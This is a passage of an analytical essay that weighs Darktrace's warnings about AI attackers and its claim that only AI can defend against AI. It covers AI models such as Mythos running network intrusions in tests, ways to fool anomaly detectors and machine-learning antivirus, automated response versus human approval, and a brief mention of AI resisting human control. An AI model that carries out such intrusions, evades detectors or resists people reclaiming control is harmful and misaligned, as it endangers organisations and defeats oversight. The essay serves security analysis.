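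The same suspicion applies to Darktrace, whose warnings about AI attackers also advertised its product. Its 2020 paper ends by recommending Antigena. Darktrace profits from fear of these attackers and so has a reason to exaggerate the danger, but the danger may still be real, and governments treated Mythos as more than marketing. A British minister told Parliament that the country's AI Security Institute was one of a handful of organisations with access to Mythos and another Anthropic model, Fable, before their release, and that it used them to identify risks. In the same exchange, published in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*, a peer said that President Trump had given Anthropic less than 90 minutes to withdraw both models from anyone who was not an American citizen.

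The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the part of GCHQ that advises British organisations on security, was also taking AI more seriously. Paul Chichester, its director of operations, said at Infosecurity Europe 2026 that over the previous year he had become less sceptical about AI's importance. He called the present a point of "maximum uncertainty" and urged organisations to prepare anyway. Computer Weekly's report of his speech does not mention Mythos, so it is better evidence of the NCSC's view of AI in general than of its view of that model.

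In his account of how attackers had taken up AI, McKenzie described an incident from early 2026 that suggests why people were worried. Attackers had worked together to find a zero-day, a flaw unknown to the software's maker, in a program for managing websites. Google learned what they were looking for, and the maker fixed the flaw before anyone could use it.

### Did the warnings foresee language models?

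Lynch and Darktrace mostly did not foresee attackers using a single general-purpose model. Darktrace's 2020 scenario gives each stage of the attack its own specialised tool. Chatbots befriend the victim's employees, one neural network guesses passwords and another picks out documents about weapons. The gang has to assemble these tools and, in several cases, adapt or train them. In the 2025 campaigns, one model did many of these jobs and chose the next steps. A company had already built it for other purposes, so the criminals did not have to.

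Darktrace could have foreseen some of this. OpenAI had announced GPT-2, the model the parliamentary witness was referring to, a month before Eagan's interview with Hackett and about a year before the paper. OpenAI had held back the full version partly because it feared misuse. But this is a mild criticism, because few people in 2020 expected such models to be running break-ins five years later.

Lynch's general remarks about AI look more accurate than his claim about attacks. He told the parliamentary group that machine learning and neural networks were having an impact, while the rule-based expert systems of the 1980s were "not shaking the world up". Language models are neural networks, so he had picked the right kind of technology. In his Archives of IT interview, he also listed machines' ability "to actually understand" among the big changes under way. He did not connect either point to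 cyber attacks.

By September 2025 Darktrace had changed its explanation to fit generative AI. Mike Beck, its chief information security officer, told Investment Reports (2025) that the technology let attackers exploit a newly disclosed flaw almost immediately, where they had once needed a team of developers. The 2020 paper had also predicted greater speed and scale, but from different tools.

The general forecast that attackers would use AI was correct but not very daring. In a survey of 400 corporate security professionals that the security company Webroot commissioned in December 2017, 91% were already worried about attackers using AI. Palmer's evidence on writing styles and the 2020 paper's description of human supervisors deserve more credit because they were specific enough to have been wrong.

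## Does defence against AI have to be AI?

Darktrace concluded from its warnings that defenders would need AI too. "Only AI can fight AI and emerge victorious," it wrote in March 2020 to promote *AI-Augmented Attacks and the Battle of the Algorithms*. That claim is too strong, because software without any AI can stop many of the attacks that move too fast for people. AI is more useful for noticing intruders who behave almost like employees, and for finding flaws in software before attackers do.

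Dixon and Eagan (2019), in *3 ways AI will change the nature of cyber attacks*, gave the fullest version of the argument, and Gustafsson made much the same case in TechHQ's *Poppy Gustafsson*. It has four premises:

- Attacks will be too fast for human teams to stop.
- There will be too many of them, because AI will do work that now takes skilled people.
- They will be too new for tools that rely on signatures.
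- They will be too well disguised, because malware will imitate trusted people and routine activity.

The conclusion is that only software that learns and acts by itself can answer them.

### Too fast and too many

Fast attacks are much older than AI attackers. This is the main objection in *Machine Speed is a lie*, a September 2026 essay by MalwareTech, the researcher who stopped the WannaCry ransomware worm in 2017. In 2003 the number of machines infected by the SQL Slammer worm doubled every 8.5 seconds, and the worm reached almost every vulnerable machine within ten minutes. Dixon and Eagan's own example of a fast attack, WannaCry, did not use AI either.

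This history also supports Darktrace's premise that people are too slow. AI might change the part of a break-in that criminals still mostly run by hand, after they have infected one machine and want the rest of the network. MalwareTech cites the security company CrowdStrike, which found that intruders in 2025 took an average of 29 minutes to reach a second machine or gain greater privileges. The fastest took 27 seconds. The average was already falling before ChatGPT appeared, so AI cannot explain the whole decline.

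MalwareTech agrees that organisations will lose if they take days to approve a response, but proposes a simpler remedy than Darktrace's. Security software can already recognise an attempt to copy login credentials from a computer's memory, which employees almost never do by accident. A fixed rule can then immediately disconnect the computer from the network and lock the user's account. Windows can also keep the credentials in a protected area that the intruder cannot read. Organisations therefore have good reason to automate their response, but the need for speed is a weak argument for using AI to do it.

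The claim about the number of attacks has better support. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) points out that most stages of a serious attack have needed skilled operators, who are scarce, and that attacks could become far more common if AI replaced these operators.

MalwareTech calls AI-run attacks "extremely rare" and doubts that they would pay. In the spring of 2026 the AI Security Institute tested Mythos ten times on a simulated, undefended company network, and it took over the whole network three times. MalwareTech puts the cost at roughly $8,000 to $42,000 per success. Human experts would need about 20 hours, according to *That Mythos Moment*, a summary of the test by the law firm Stephenson Harwood. Mythos therefore cost about $400 to $2,100 per hour of human work replaced, and a criminal could probably hire people for less. But these figures are a poor guide to later years,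 because Mythos was still improving as the institute raised its computing budget, and the price of a given level of AI ability tends to fall.

An increase in attacks also matters less if one measure stops them all. If every computer has its own administrator password, a password stolen from one will not unlock the others, however many attackers try it. MalwareTech expects most attackers who meet such barriers to give up and look for an easier victim.

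AI may weaken "defence in depth", the strategy of putting several imperfect barriers in an intruder's way. The strategy relies partly on attackers running out of time or patience, but software can keep trying. In the Georgetown University Center for Security and Emerging Technology's *Anthropic’s AI Attack Threatens the Strategy at the Foundation of Cybersecurity* (2025), Andrew Lohn, a researcher at the centre, argues that adaptive attackers working at large scale threaten this approach.

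### Too new and too well disguised

Signatures miss new attacks, and anomaly detection can catch some of them. According to VentureBeat, Darktrace reported that it had detected suspicious activity on Palo Alto firewalls 17 days before anyone disclosed the flaw involved. Fixed rules about behaviour are a third option. An intruder who gets in through an unknown flaw still has to steal credentials and move between machines, and such rules can recognise many of those steps.

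Rules work badly when the intruder does only what employees do, such as logging in with a valid password and opening files. A model of each person's usual behaviour has an advantage here. This is the best case for Darktrace's approach, and it is close to the BBC problem that Lynch said started him thinking.

Dixon and Eagan presented malware that blends in with "routine activity" as a problem for traditional tools, but it is a worse problem for software like Darktrace's, which looks for departures from routine and would find nothing if the imitation were perfect. In the CSET paper *AI and the Future of Cyber Competition*, Hoffman (2021) adds that an intruder can interact with a detector until the detector treats the intruder's presence as normal.

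The marketing laptop in the earlier example had never sent more than 300 megabytes in an hour. An intruder could steal three gigabytes without exceeding that maximum by sending 250 megabytes an hour for twelve hours, spread over two working days.

Staying within normal limits would disguise the intruder's attack but slow it down, which usually gives people longer to respond. Darktrace's premises about speed and disguise are therefore in tension. AI could still help the attacker by running hundreds of slow thefts at once.

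### Can attackers fool the defender's AI?

Hoffman argues more broadly that machine learning gives attackers something new to attack. Programmers can usually patch an ordinary software flaw, but a flaw in a learned model comes from the way it draws conclusions from data. Developers have to retrain the model to fix it, which may create another weakness.

Researchers at the security firm Skylight Cyber showed how this could work against Cylance's antivirus product. They found strings of characters that the product associated with harmless files and added them to 384 malicious ones. The product then classified 84% of these files as harmless. Cylance disputed that the trick was a "universal bypass" and said it had fixed the flaw.

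Darktrace is less exposed to this kind of attack in one respect, because its software learns each network separately. An attacker who bought a copy would not discover what a particular customer's model treats as normal. But the software learns from live traffic, which an intruder already inside the network can influence.

Hoffman also cites a calculation by CrowdStrike's chief scientist, Sven Krasser. If a detector catches 99% of attacks, an attacker who makes 500 attempts has a more than 99% chance of getting past it at least once. This assumes that the attempts are independent and that the defender does nothing after hundreds of detections. That is unrealistic for a single company, but more realistic when a criminal attacks 500 companies and needs to get into only one. So if AI makes attacks much more numerous, it will strain AI detectors too.

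Hoffman was not arguing against using machine learning. Schneier (2021), in *The Future of Machine Learning and Cybersecurity*, summarised a later CSET report, which forecast that machine learning would bring defenders incremental gains unless there were further breakthroughs. The report came out before ChatGPT, and there have been breakthroughs since.

### Letting software act alone

Software that acts on a mistaken alert can interrupt legitimate work. Darktrace's main answer is to isolate "only the unusual activity", as Max Heinemeyer of Darktrace put it in Expert Insights' *A War Of Algorithms*. The interviewee in Information Age's *What is the backstory of Darktrace and its technology?* described automatic action as a way to slow an attack while people decide what to do.

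Small responses can be worthwhile even when most alerts are false. Suppose that one alert in fifty is real and each alert blocks one computer for ten minutes. For every attack it interrupts, the company suffers 49 mistaken blocks, or about eight hours of lost computer time. A ransomware attack would do much more damage than that, but the blocks would not be worthwhile if the blocked computer were controlling a factory or monitoring patients.

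The other safeguard is human approval, in which the software proposes an action and a person confirms it. That person may have context that the software lacks, such as that the marketing team has just hired an agency in Singapore. But if a request waits until morning, approval will come too late to stop an intruder who needs 29 minutes. Requiring approval for everything would also bring back the problem of numbers. Hoffman (2021), in *Making AI Work for Cyber Defense*, argued that machine learning must work reliably under sustained attack "without constant human supervision" if it is to put defenders on equal terms with attackers.

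A sensible compromise is to let the software impose brief, reversible limits on ordinary computers, but require a person's approval before it extends them or touches critical systems. That person needs to understand the reason for the proposed action. Gustafsson said in Computer Weekly's *Darktrace CEO Poppy Gustafsson on her AI Safety Summit goals* (2023) that Darktrace had hired a games designer early on to show users what its AI was doing. She also wanted a "human failsafe mode" that let people take over. Dixon and Eagan likewise expected human teams to oversee the AI's decisions, so Darktrace's position was more moderate than its slogan.

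### Finding flaws first

In *The Digital Security Equilibrium* (Blavatnik School of Government, 2025), Ciaran Martin, who founded the NCSC and ran it until 2020, gave three reasons why cyber attacks had caused societies a great deal of harm but no catastrophe. He argued that people do not entrust human safety entirely to computers, that only a few capable groups, which usually have reasons for restraint, have had the most destructive tools, and that defenders can use the same technology as attackers.

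Martin worried most that AI would put destructive tools within reach of more people, including terrorists who would not hold back. He thought defenders could keep pace if governments and security companies made the effort.

His point about safety also weakens the claim that only AI can defend against AI. When Britain's air traffic control system failed by accident in August 2023, the planes already in the air landed safely using backup communications and manual flying. Such backups don't need AI and can also limit the damage from an AI attack.

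Martin was optimistic about AI in defence, but for a different use from Darktrace's. In Computer Weekly's *Ciaran Martin* (2025), he noted that attackers scan for flaws to exploit while defenders scan for them to fix, and said this should mostly favour defenders. Mythos applied this idea on a large scale in 2026. It found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, according to Stephenson Harwood. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave selected technology companies, security firms and infrastructure maintainers access to Mythos so that they could fix flaws before attackers had similar tools.

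This kind of defence doesn't depend on a model of normal behaviour, which an intruder could imitate. Once an organisation has installed a fix, neither human nor AI attackers can use the flaw against it. But someone has to write each fix and every organisation has to install it, while an attacker needs to find only one organisation that hasn't. Defenders also lose their head start when attackers get a comparable model. And no fix will stop an employee who misuses legitimate access, so finding flaws cannot replace the kind of monitoring Darktrace sells.

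Researchers have not settled whether AI helps attackers or defenders more. CSET's *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists 44 likely effects and concludes that no single answer covers them all. *Tipping the Scales* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, says AI has helped defenders so far but warns that the newest models could favour attackers.

### AI as a security technology

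Darktrace sees hostile people using AI as the danger and better AI for defenders as the remedy. Ben Lyons, its policy director, expressed both views in Appraise Network's *In conversation with Ben Lyons* (2025), where he called AI a "double-edged sword" in security and described Darktrace's staff as "AI optimists".

Neither Lyons nor Gustafsson opposed regulation. Gustafsson told Computer Weekly that safety, regulation and adoption went together, because people take up technology faster when they trust it. She wanted AI companies to get meaningful consent for the data they used in training, but added, "let's not stymie innovation". Lyons wanted regulators to have the authority and skills to keep up with the technology. He mentioned the British government's plan for separate rules on the most powerful models without saying whether he supported it.

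Darktrace's leaders said much less about restraint. Dixon and Eagan wrote of an "AI arms race" and called for investment in defensive technology. They did not discuss whether developers should withhold a model that would help attackers, the way Anthropic later withheld Mythos.

Gustafsson did address the loss of control over AI, at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. *AI Safety Summit discussions not focused on killer robots, says Darktrace boss* (Landi, 2023) reported that she had worried the delegates would spend too long on "hypothetical risks of the future". After a session on loss of control, she said that AI was not wrestling control from people: "We are giving AI control and we have a choice". This is a fair point about how much to delegate, and it fits her wish for a human failsafe, but it does not address an AI system that resists when people try to take control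 back.

Lynch's position is less clear. He feared evil people more than machines. His remark about AI regulating financial markets follows the same reasoning as Darktrace's argument, but he said only that this "may" be needed. In the same session, according to Tromans, he also raised the need for AI systems to explain their answers. In his 2021 article for International Business Times UK, he wrote that AI commonly repels AI attacks, which is a weaker claim than that only AI can. The article does not discuss regulation, restraint or AI escaping human control.

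### The people selling the remedy

Darktrace had a commercial interest in both its warnings and its remedy. In 2026 it reported that security professionals it had surveyed named "insufficient knowledge or use of AI-driven countermeasures" among their main obstacles, and it then presented its own software as the answer.

This interest is a reason to look for alternatives that a seller might leave out, though it does not refute the argument. Dixon and Eagan compare AI with staff who respond by hand and with tools that recognise only predictable attacks, but they do not mention automatic quarantine by fixed rules, which many customers already have. Gustafsson deserves some credit for telling TechHQ that patching, firewalls and antivirus software remained "very important", since Darktrace often disparaged such products in its marketing.

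People outside Darktrace also have commercial interests. According to Computer Weekly, Martin chairs the British arm of the security company CyberCX, is a managing director at Paladin Capital and advises two other firms.

Lynch was sceptical of people selling AI. Tromans reported that he told the parliamentary group in 2017 that 90% of the machine-learning proposals he saw as an investor did not really have AI, and that most companies "will demo very well, but not work in the real world". A buyer could reasonably apply the same scepticism to Darktrace.
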